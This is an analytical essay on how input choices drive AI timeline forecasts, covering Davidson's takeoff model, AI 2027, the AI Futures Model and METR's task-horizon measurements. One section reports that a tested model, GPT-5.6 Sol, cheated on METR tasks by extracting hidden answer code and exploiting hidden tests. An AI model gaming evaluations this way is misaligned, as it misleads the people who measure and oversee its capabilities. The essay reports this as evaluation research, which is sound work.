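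With returns of 1.25, software efficiency grows by about 31 per cent a year if cumulative spending grows by 25 per cent a year, and it doubles every 2.2 years. Returns of 1.25 correspond to β = 0.8 in the AI Futures Model's equation for software progress, because β is the inverse of the returns when there is no parallelisation penalty. Once AI does the research, software progress can sustain itself if returns are above 1 and nothing else limits it.

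Hardware research has higher returns than software research, but hardware progress responds slowly to increased spending. If growth in annual spending on hardware research rose from 5 to 17 per cent, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10 per cent a year, because past spending makes up most of the total. This delay may partly explain why Davidson's list includes the returns to software but not the returns to hardware.

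The parallelisation penalty reflects duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one new idea. Models usually count N researchers as N^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Ten times as many researchers make research five times as fast if λ = 0.7, but only 1.26 times as fast if λ = 0.1.

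λ matters more as the research workforce grows, and AI could make the workforce very large. A thousandfold increase in the workforce makes research 126 times faster if λ is 0.7, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.1. λ would matter much less in a model without AI researchers, because the number of people would limit how far apart the two results could be.

### Substitution between labour and compute

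The sixth input in Davidson's ranking is the degree to which extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. Economists often describe this substitution with a parameter, ρ. One task can replace another completely when ρ = 1, and the scarcest task increasingly limits total output as ρ falls.

Davidson's upper limit of 1/(1 − x)³ on the gain from automating a share x of tasks is one case of the formula

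1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

for negative values of ρ. The exponent is 3 at his best guess of ρ = −0.5. Other values give very different results once AI automates most tasks:

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 75% | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

The highest predicted speed-up is only about twice the lowest at 20 per cent automation, but 64 times the lowest at 75 per cent. Observations of how much today's AI speeds up research can't narrow the range for this input much, because its possible values imply similar speed-ups until AI automates a large share of the work.

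The same mathematics applies to labour and compute. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and neither people nor AI workers can replace it entirely. Suppose labour and compute initially matter equally, and AI increases labour a hundredfold while compute for experiments stays the same. Research effort then rises about 50 times if labour and compute are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) and 10 times if ρ = 0. At ρ = −0.5 it rises only 3.3 times, and even unlimited labour couldn't more than quadruple it.

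Davidson includes such limits for equipment in hardware research and for compute in software research. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Changing this number alone can reverse a model's prediction about whether a large AI workforce would cause a rapid takeoff.

### What moves the Full Takeoff Model's dates

Davidson's list ranks inputs by their effect on takeoff speed, which isn't the same as their effect on the date of full automation. Several separate comparisons show how far that date moves from the best-guess scenario or, for two of the changes, from the Bio Anchors date:

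| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Training requirement cut from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP, and the gap from 4 to 3 orders of magnitude | 6 years earlier |
| AI speeds up research and growth before AGI, compared with Bio Anchors | About 6 years earlier |
| Extra thinking time can replace some training | About 5 years earlier |
| Parallelisation penalty changed from 0.7 to 0.1 | 5 years later |
| Faster software progress at present | 2 to 5 years earlier |
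| Faster growth of training budgets, compared with Bio Anchors | About 2 years earlier |

Some rows in the table change an input while others add a mechanism, and the changes aren't sized using common percentiles, so the figures don't give a proper ranking. The training requirement still clearly comes first, because its plausible range is far wider than the three orders of magnitude in the table. Extra thinking time ranks seventh for takeoff speed but has one of the larger effects on the date. The reviewer thought the outputs were so sensitive to it that Davidson should include it by default.

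For a given training requirement, a larger compute gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full study, explains that a slow takeoff gives weaker AI systems more time to accelerate AI development. Davidson therefore expects AGI by 2060 unless the training requirement is large and the gap is small, which means the two inputs interact.

### Updating the inputs to recent data

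The user who updated the Full Takeoff Model's inputs tested the two main changes, 12-fold yearly growth of effective compute and a lower training requirement, separately as well as together. The model gave these dates for full automation:

| | Original requirement | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

(The update's headline forecast of around 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of them slower.)

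The lower requirement moves the date about eight years earlier with the original growth rates and six years earlier with the faster ones. Faster growth moves it about five years earlier with the original requirement and three years earlier with the lower one. The requirement therefore has the larger effect, whichever is changed first. It also keeps more of its effect than it would if effective compute grew 12-fold every year until AGI, because the model caps the share of the world's compute that goes to the largest training run, and growth slows once companies reach that cap.

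The new growth figures affect the result less than the new training requirement, but they have better evidence behind them. They come from Epoch AI's measurements of training runs and algorithms. For the training requirement, the user guessed that systems available in late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible. The user then added the rest of Davidson's compute gap to the 10²⁷ FLOP.

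This way of setting the requirement reverses the gap's effect on the date. Davidson fixed the finishing point, so a larger gap meant that useful AI arrived sooner and could help with the remaining work. In the update, a larger gap delays full automation because the starting point is fixed instead. Its conservative scenario widens the gap between 1 and 100 per cent automation from six to eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement a hundredfold. An input's effect can therefore change sign when a modeller fixes a different quantity, even if the equations stay the same.

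### Assumptions that never appear in the ranking

Davidson multiplies software efficiency by the amount of computation, so a better algorithm helps a small training run by the same factor as a large one. The reviewer argued that better algorithms may help large runs more, citing a comparison of transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called LSTMs. In that comparison, the advantage of transformers grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating that trend from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would add a further factor of about 150.

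The model's date moves by about two years per order of magnitude, so one such advance would bring it forward by roughly four years. This would be one of the larger effects in the table of dates, but the model has no input for such an advance. The extrapolation covers 12 orders of magnitude and rests on one design change, so it is weak evidence for the figure of 150 but better evidence that the multiplication is worth testing.

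Investment also shows how a model's design determines which inputs a sensitivity analysis can rank. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets how fast spending grows and makes it accelerate once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks. He acknowledges that this doesn't model companies' reasons for investing. *GATE* calculates investment inside the model and includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. Investment growth is therefore an output of GATE, so a sensitivity analysis can't rank it as an input. Any influence it has would appear under adjustment costs and the other inputs that determine how much investment pays.

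### Inputs that recur

Two newer models drop the fixed training requirement. Kwa's model starts from the share of AI research that AI already automates, and Tadepalli's asks only whether software progress could keep accelerating. Their results can be set beside the older ones:

| Model | Output | Leading inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Date of transformative AI | Training requirement | Dates at three values |
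| Direct Approach | Date of transformative AI | Length of convincing text; judges' slowdown factor | Readers' changes to one input at a time |
| Full Takeoff Model | Length of takeoff | Training requirement; compute gap; parallelisation penalty | One-at-a-time analysis |
| Full Takeoff Model | Date of full automation | Training requirement | Separate comparisons and a test of two inputs together |
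| Kwa | Date of 99% automation of AI research | Speed of automation; diminishing returns to software research | Median date at each value, with other inputs random |
| Tadepalli | Whether a software-driven explosion is possible | Efficiency growth; research staff growth | First-order Sobol indices |

The distance to the milestone is the input that most often dominates these models. It is the training requirement in Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model, and the Direct Approach calculates it from the length of text and the slowdown factor. Davidson took his distribution for the requirement from Bio Anchors, so these aren't three independent findings. The speed of automation in Kwa's model plays a similar role to Davidson's compute gap, because both determine how much more progress AI needs before it can do nearly everything.

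The productivity of software research is the other recurring input. Davidson's ranking includes it as returns to software and Kwa's as diminishing returns, while Tadepalli uses efficiency growth, which measures the resulting progress. Research productivity has a large effect whenever AI contributes to AI research, because small differences in it then compound.

Other inputs matter mainly because of how a particular model works. The slowdown factor exists only because the Direct Approach defines success by what a human judge can detect. The relative ease of automating AI research affects Davidson's takeoff length mainly because he measures the start of takeoff by automation in the wider economy. Better estimates of these two inputs would improve the models that use them, but a forecaster with a different model would learn much more from a better estimate of the returns to software research.

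## How far measured task horizons depend on analysis choices

Many newer forecasts start from the task horizon instead of a training requirement. A horizon is the output of a small statistical model rather than a direct measurement, and researchers have to choose the tasks, the shape of the curve and a rule for scoring cheating. They can therefore test how sensitive the horizon is to these choices by analysing the same test results in different ways, without running a forecast.

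These choices can affect a forecast by changing the estimate of the current horizon or of the trend across past systems. In the toy model, the current horizon determines how many doublings remain (n), and the trend determines how long each one takes (d).

### From test results to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a set called HCAST, and five AI research tasks called RE-Bench. In a note of March 2026, METR describes how it finds the horizon h and slope β that make a system's passes and failures on these tasks most likely. It maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

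w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

S is the system's success rate on a task, and p is the rate the logistic curve predicts for a task of that length. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The 50% horizon is h itself. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

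q horizon = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its β was about 0.6.

A horizon averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

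### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The fitting method penalises a wrong prediction more heavily when the prediction was confident. If the curve gives a system a 50 per cent chance of completing a task and the system fails, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.7. If the curve gives it a 99.9 per cent chance, the penalty for failing is log 1,000, or about 6.9, about ten times as much. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those few failures strongly influence the fit.

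The fit reduces the penalty by making the curve shallower, so that it predicts more failures on easy tasks. A shallower curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks. It drops to 80% success at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks could correct this, but none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

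METR tested how results on short tasks affect measured horizons by counting Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the system's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other systems' 50% horizons changed much less, because Opus 4.6's was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

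Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on β² that pulled every curve towards a shallow slope. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent.

### The March 2026 reanalysis

METR then tried other choices that it considered reasonable. The effects on recent systems were:

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
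| Different success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | About 30% lower (0 to 60% possible) | About 20% higher (0 to 50% possible) |

METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It estimates the effect by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the resulting interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities.

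One alternative curve caps predicted success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task counts less against the fit. Another gives every system the same slope, which cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The common-slope curve made the best predictions, which is a good case for the lower figure, but several others, including the standard curve, did nearly as well.

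Estimating the horizon from private tasks alone is a check for contamination, because 34 of the 228 tasks are public and may have been in a system's training data. Without those 34, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which rewards optimising code. The more likely explanation for the drop is therefore that a handful of tasks can move the estimate by several hours.

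Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Guesses are common among the longest tasks, where they matter most. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

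Random errors of this kind tend to inflate the longest horizons. The longest recorded task lengths are disproportionately overestimates, so a system that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one. Since METR can't remove the errors, it added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with no errors. This correction cut the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36 per cent, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

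The extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the measured horizon rose by between 0 and 150 per cent. Reversing increases of that size would reduce the horizon by between 0 and 60 per cent, the same range that METR says it can't rule out.

Another problem with the human times has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, although the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis with code written mostly by AI, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR didn't test this in its March note. Most of METR's adjustments lower the 50% horizon, but that doesn't show that the published figures are too high.

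### Combining the choices

The choices also interact, so their separate effects can't simply be multiplied. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 allow a comparison of three choices together. The 50% horizons below are in hours, and the two uncorrected figures for the common slope are worked back from METR's percentages:

| Tasks and correction | Standard curve | Common slope |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12.0 | 8.4 |
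| All tasks, corrected for noise | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 | 5.6 |

With all tasks and no noise correction, switching to the common slope lowers the horizon by 30 per cent, but after the correction it raises the horizon slightly. If the three changes acted independently, their separate reductions would combine to give a horizon of 3.2 hours, but making all three changes together gives 5.6 hours.

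The toy model's baseline starts from a horizon of 12 hours and needs seven doublings to reach 1,536 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours adds 1.2 doublings, or about six months at five months per doubling. Every value in the table lies within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the choice of curve and the noise correction matter less than the shortage of informative tasks.

### Scoring cheating

METR (2026) found a much larger effect in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

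METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column gives the toy model's wait from each starting horizon, with the required horizon still at 1,536 hours and each doubling taking five months:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 35 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 22 |
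| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given | Under 13 |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the choice of curve changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of only about 1.5. Counting attempts that exploited a flaw in the test as successes gives the system credit for the exploit, while counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the task without one. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong system.

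METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading systems. That is a reasonable way to assess the system's risks, but a forecaster can't use that judgment as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

### The doubling time

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, but leaves the doubling time unchanged. This helps explain why ErnestScribbler found the trend much more robust than the horizons. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

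METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested. If it did, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones. The measured horizons of the strongest systems would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

An early version of METR's horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also tests the trend using only systems from 2023 to 2025 and excluding the shortest tasks. The growth rate was within 11 per cent of the rate since 2019, though Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend may have accelerated in 2024.

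By January 2026, the choice of start year made a much bigger difference. METR published doubling times for three periods, using both the original suite of 170 tasks and the current one. Seven doublings at each rate would take:

| Systems released since | Old suite, days per doubling | New suite, days per doubling | Old suite, months for seven | New suite, months for seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 45 | 45 |
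| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 38 | 30 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 25 | 20 |

With the new suite, moving the start year from 2019 to 2024 shortens the wait by 25 months. Varying d across its full range in the toy model, from 3 to 7 months per doubling, changes the wait by 28 months. A forecaster who treats the start year as a technical detail may therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about d by choosing one, without noticing.

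Changing the task suite matters less, but it still shortens the wait by eight months for systems since 2023. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. The old and new suites give the same doubling time since 2019 partly because METR reused the old estimates for systems from before 2023.

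Adding later systems has changed these figures little. Poleg, whose website charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. Seven doublings would take 43 months at the first rate and 30 months at the second. A few more systems are unlikely to remove this difference between start years.

The best start year depends on whether the pace of progress changed. The longest series gives the most precise estimate if the pace was constant, but if it sped up, including older systems makes the current doubling time look too long. Epoch AI finds a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's series in October 2024, and a larger one in its own index of AI capabilities in April 2024. This favours a recent start year, but a fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days would mean growth more than twice as fast, a bigger change than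 the 40 per cent Epoch AI finds in the same series. METR also gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure. For systems since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, or 25 to 37 months for seven doublings.

Part of the acceleration could come from METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fits a flexible curve instead. This curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system needs less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading systems crossed most of the flat range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes.

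The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since then. The horizon grew from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months. Correcting for noise made little difference for earlier systems, but correcting Opus 4.6's horizon lengthens the doubling time to 4.0 months. Over seven doublings, that adds about four months to the wait. An estimate from two systems is crude, but it shows that a bias in only the newest results affects both n and d.

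*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend if each new system solves one more task. This is partly right, because if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, solving a few more tasks multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of hours. But that doesn't determine how many more tasks each new system solves, or how often a better system appears. The methods in METR's reanalysis that don't assume a logistic curve also gave broadly similar horizons for Opus 4.6.

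### Other kinds of tasks

Resampling METR's tasks can't show how well AI systems would do on work unlike any task in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

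METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evidence on the abilities most relevant to automating AI research. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A fitted curve can't give a meaningful horizon for that kind of work, because the systems never succeeded at it.

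Real research tasks also give lower horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

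That is far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, but it implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's estimates. The calculation is rough because it uses only two success rates for each date and the mix of tasks may have changed. The mix matters a great deal because agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

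Starting the toy model from 2.2 hours instead of 12 would add about two and a half doublings, or 12 months at five months per doubling, if the required horizon stayed at 1,536 hours. But the required horizon would then have to be measured on OpenAI's tasks too. If the same milestone corresponds to a proportionally shorter horizon on those tasks, the number of doublings doesn't change.

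## What dominates timeline models built on task horizons

Turning a measured horizon into a date takes four inputs: the present horizon, the horizon the milestone requires, the present doubling time (d in the toy model), and the change in doubling time from one doubling to the next (g). Tests of current systems estimate the present horizon and doubling time, with the errors already described. They provide much less evidence about the required horizon and g, because no one has yet built a system that can replace a coding staff.

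### The AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic's horizon method starts in early 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its median doubling time is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

In each simulation, the code draws a value for each uncertain input, picks an exponential or a faster-than-exponential trend, and calculates when the horizon reaches the required length. It then shortens the wait, because better AI should speed up research along the way, and adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap enough. With the inputs set to their medians, this method gives January 2027 for the faster trend and September 2028 for the exponential one.

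The first stage is simple enough to analyse by hand. These are the months from early 2025 until the horizon reaches the required length, using Lifland's ranges and leaving out the research speedup:

| Change to the inputs | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None (all at medians) | 73 | 37 |
| Required horizon from 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 | 28 to 41 |
| First doubling from 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 | 21 to 74 |
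| Starting horizon cut to 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

The required horizon has much less effect on the wait when horizon growth accelerates. Raising the required horizon 14,400-fold adds 62 months to the wait under exponential growth but only 13 under accelerating growth. The doubling time keeps its full proportional effect, as d did in the toy model, so it becomes by far the most important of these inputs.

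### Why an accelerating trend has a ceiling

If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total wait for an endless series of doublings is

T = d + 0.9d + 0.81d + …

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so T − 0.9T = d, and T = 10d. This is the toy model's d/g limit, which holds however many doublings the milestone requires. The limit ranges from 30 to 70 months, depending on d. In the AI 2027 model it is 45 months, which ends in late 2028, and the research speedup shortens it further.

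The last row of the table comes from a test in which one reader changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal used the result in a June 2025 critique of the model. Fifteen minutes is 60 billion times as long as 15 nanoseconds, so the change adds about 36 doublings. These add more than 13 years to the wait under exponential growth but only eight months under accelerating growth.

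In the full simulation, the 36 extra doublings left the most likely date in mid-2026 but moved the median from about 2027 to 2035. Another critic's conclusion that the forecast was almost completely insensitive to what AI can do now is therefore right about the most likely date but not about the median. The accelerating runs, 45 per cent of Lifland's total, give early dates whatever the starting horizon, so they set most of the lower half of the distribution. The next 5 per cent of runs, up to the median, come from the slower trends, which take many years to complete the extra doublings.

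A realistic change to the starting horizon shows the same behaviour. Doubling it from 15 to 30 minutes saves 4.5 months if growth is exponential and less than one month if it accelerates. In the accelerating model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months whatever the starting horizon, so a longer starting horizon removes only the last and shortest doubling. If each doubling's duration instead depended on the horizon already reached, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be on an earlier, much slower part of the curve and would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

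Lifland at first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different results. He also defended the peak around 2027, saying he expected growth in investment and research staff to slow from about 2029. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. He said he would have given strong acceleration a much lower probability if current systems had been that weak. This is a fair defence of the original forecast, since he chose the probability with 15-minute horizons in mind. It also means that testing the starting horizon properly requires changing that probability too.

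The developers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that more empirical validation would be good but didn't think it was feasible for a model that includes every important factor. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

### Inputs the original version left out of the ranking

The original code fixed the reduction at 10 per cent per doubling. At Lifland's other medians, a 5 per cent reduction gives a wait of 51 months and a 15 per cent reduction gives 28. This 23-month difference is larger than the one from varying the required horizon in the accelerating case, but because the reduction was fixed, it contributed nothing to the variance within those runs. Lifland's revised version in mid-2025 made the reduction uncertain and allowed acceleration to begin later. Together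 with changes to the research speedup, these revisions moved his median about two years later.

Past data couldn't have determined the value either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

The research speedup had a large effect too. In the developers' preferred method, which starts from a research benchmark, removing it made Lifland's median four years later. The speedup starts at about 1.1 and grows as AI approaches the milestone. titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent over roughly that period, so the equation probably exaggerated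 the early gains.

The benchmark method depends less on acceleration because it follows the horizon only to a lower threshold, about half a month of work. Reaching that threshold takes about 18 months at median inputs. Six further gaps, such as learning to work in large codebases, then add about 24 months. The lengths of these gaps are direct guesses.

### The horizon's role in the AI Futures Model

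The AI Futures Model uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the trend of horizons over time into a trend of horizons against effective compute.
2. Extend that trend until it reaches the required horizon, and read off the effective compute.
3. Assume that AI can do all coding tasks at that level, and fit a curve for the share it can do at lower levels.
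4. Simulate how quickly a leading company accumulates effective compute, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI.

The doubling difficulty growth factor enters at the second step and equals 1 − g in the toy model. With a factor of 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. With a factor of 0.9, each doubling takes 10 per cent fewer orders of magnitude than the last, so the ceiling applies to effective compute instead of time. If the next doubling requires a tenfold increase, all future doublings together require at most ten tenfold increases. The number of years this takes depends on how fast companies buy chips and improve software.

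Lifland ran into this limit while answering a question about the model. Starting from the website's settings, he could delay the automated coder until about 2040 by raising the growth factor to 0.99 or by lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months. Raising the required horizon to its slider's maximum didn't delay it that long.

Kwa summarised the results of the developers' basic sensitivity analysis after discussing the model with them:

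| Output | Leading input | Other influential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the automated coder | Doubling difficulty growth factor | Present doubling time; required horizon |
| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | How fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute | Research taste of the first automated coder; gap between median and top researchers; software progress in 2024; cost of having less compute for experiments; research speed with unlimited coding labour; distance from the best AI researcher to a top expert in every field |

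Some inputs in the last column rank high mainly because their ranges are wide. The 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed, and Kwa gives this width as the main reason for the input's influence.

### Three tests of the same input

Changing the growth factor can move the forecast date of the automated coder by years. Kwa says in his METR note that it can move the date from 2028 to 2049. A reader who set it to 1 on the website got 2042. Kokotajlo reports in the AI Futures Project's post that switching to exponential growth moves his own date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also shortens the doubling time to about four months.

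All three late dates assume a factor of 1, as Kwa made clear in a later exchange with Lifland. The fifteen-year difference between 2034 and 2049 must therefore come from the other inputs. The required horizon probably accounts for much of it. Kokotajlo's median was three years of work, while the version Kwa was discussing had Lifland's median of 125 years. The toy model shows how much this matters. Starting from 12 hours, with a first doubling of five months, the waits in months are:

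| Required horizon | Doublings | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 7.4 | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| 3 working years | 9.0 | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| 125 working years | 14.3 | 72 | 39 | 33 |

The value of g therefore matters more than twice as much to someone who requires a 125-year horizon as to someone who requires a three-year one. When the requirement is low, a shorter doubling time also offsets most of the delay from assuming exponential rather than accelerating growth. With a three-year requirement and four-month doublings, exponential growth gives a wait of 36 months, five more than in the accelerating case. This resembles Kokotajlo's move from 2029 to 2030.

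The tests also cover different ranges. Kwa gives results for both ends of a range that begins with strong acceleration, whereas Kokotajlo measures only the change from his own setting to exponential growth. The forecast date doesn't shift evenly across the range. Lifland got January 2040 with a factor of 0.99 and the reader got 2042 with a factor of 1, so if their other settings matched, raising the factor by that last hundredth delayed the date by about two years.

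Kwa's model assumes that compute grows more slowly after about 2030, so each doubling remaining by then takes longer, which makes the late dates even later. The toy model has no such slowdown, which is one reason its largest difference is under three years while Kwa's is 21.

Even a consistent baseline wouldn't make the test fair, because the meaning of the required horizon depends on the trend. Kokotajlo reads a horizon of X as the task length above which you'd do better to hire a human. On that reading, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Anyone who assumes an exponential trend needs another interpretation of the horizon, and probably another requirement. In the toy model, moving from g = 0.1 to g = 0 while cutting the requirement from 125 years to three years adds only six months, compared with 33 months if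 the requirement stays fixed. The 21-year swing may therefore overstate the real uncertainty, because it pairs exponential growth with a requirement chosen for an accelerating trend.

### Does an accelerating horizon mean earlier automation?

The main theoretical argument for acceleration is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. The developers also argue that long tasks require few skills that medium-length tasks don't. They guessed that going from one week to one year might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each of these ranges spans about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess matches a model in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. titotal doubted the guess because an amateur with tutorials can often complete a week-long job, but a year-long one takes real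 experience. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from, titotal argued.

Another reader questioned whether the argument has any bearing on the date. Suppose AI needs capability level 4 to replace a coding staff, and forecasters expect the horizon to pass three years at that level. If they then learn that the horizon passes three years at level 2, they have learned something about how horizons relate to capability, but replacing the staff still requires level 4. The model nevertheless brings the date forward, because it defines the milestone by the horizon.

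Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system can do the job. This is reasonable if the long tasks resemble the staff's work. But on this argument, the growth factor matters only to the extent that the required horizon is right, and neither side had a measurement that could show how closely the tasks match that work.

The recent data don't settle the factor either. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against the view that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the predicted acceleration, partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where it isn't supposed to accelerate. He also thought that AI companies had gained a temporary boost by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and that they couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it used most of their training compute. Kwa thinks estimates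 of coding uplift already count against a date as late as 2049.

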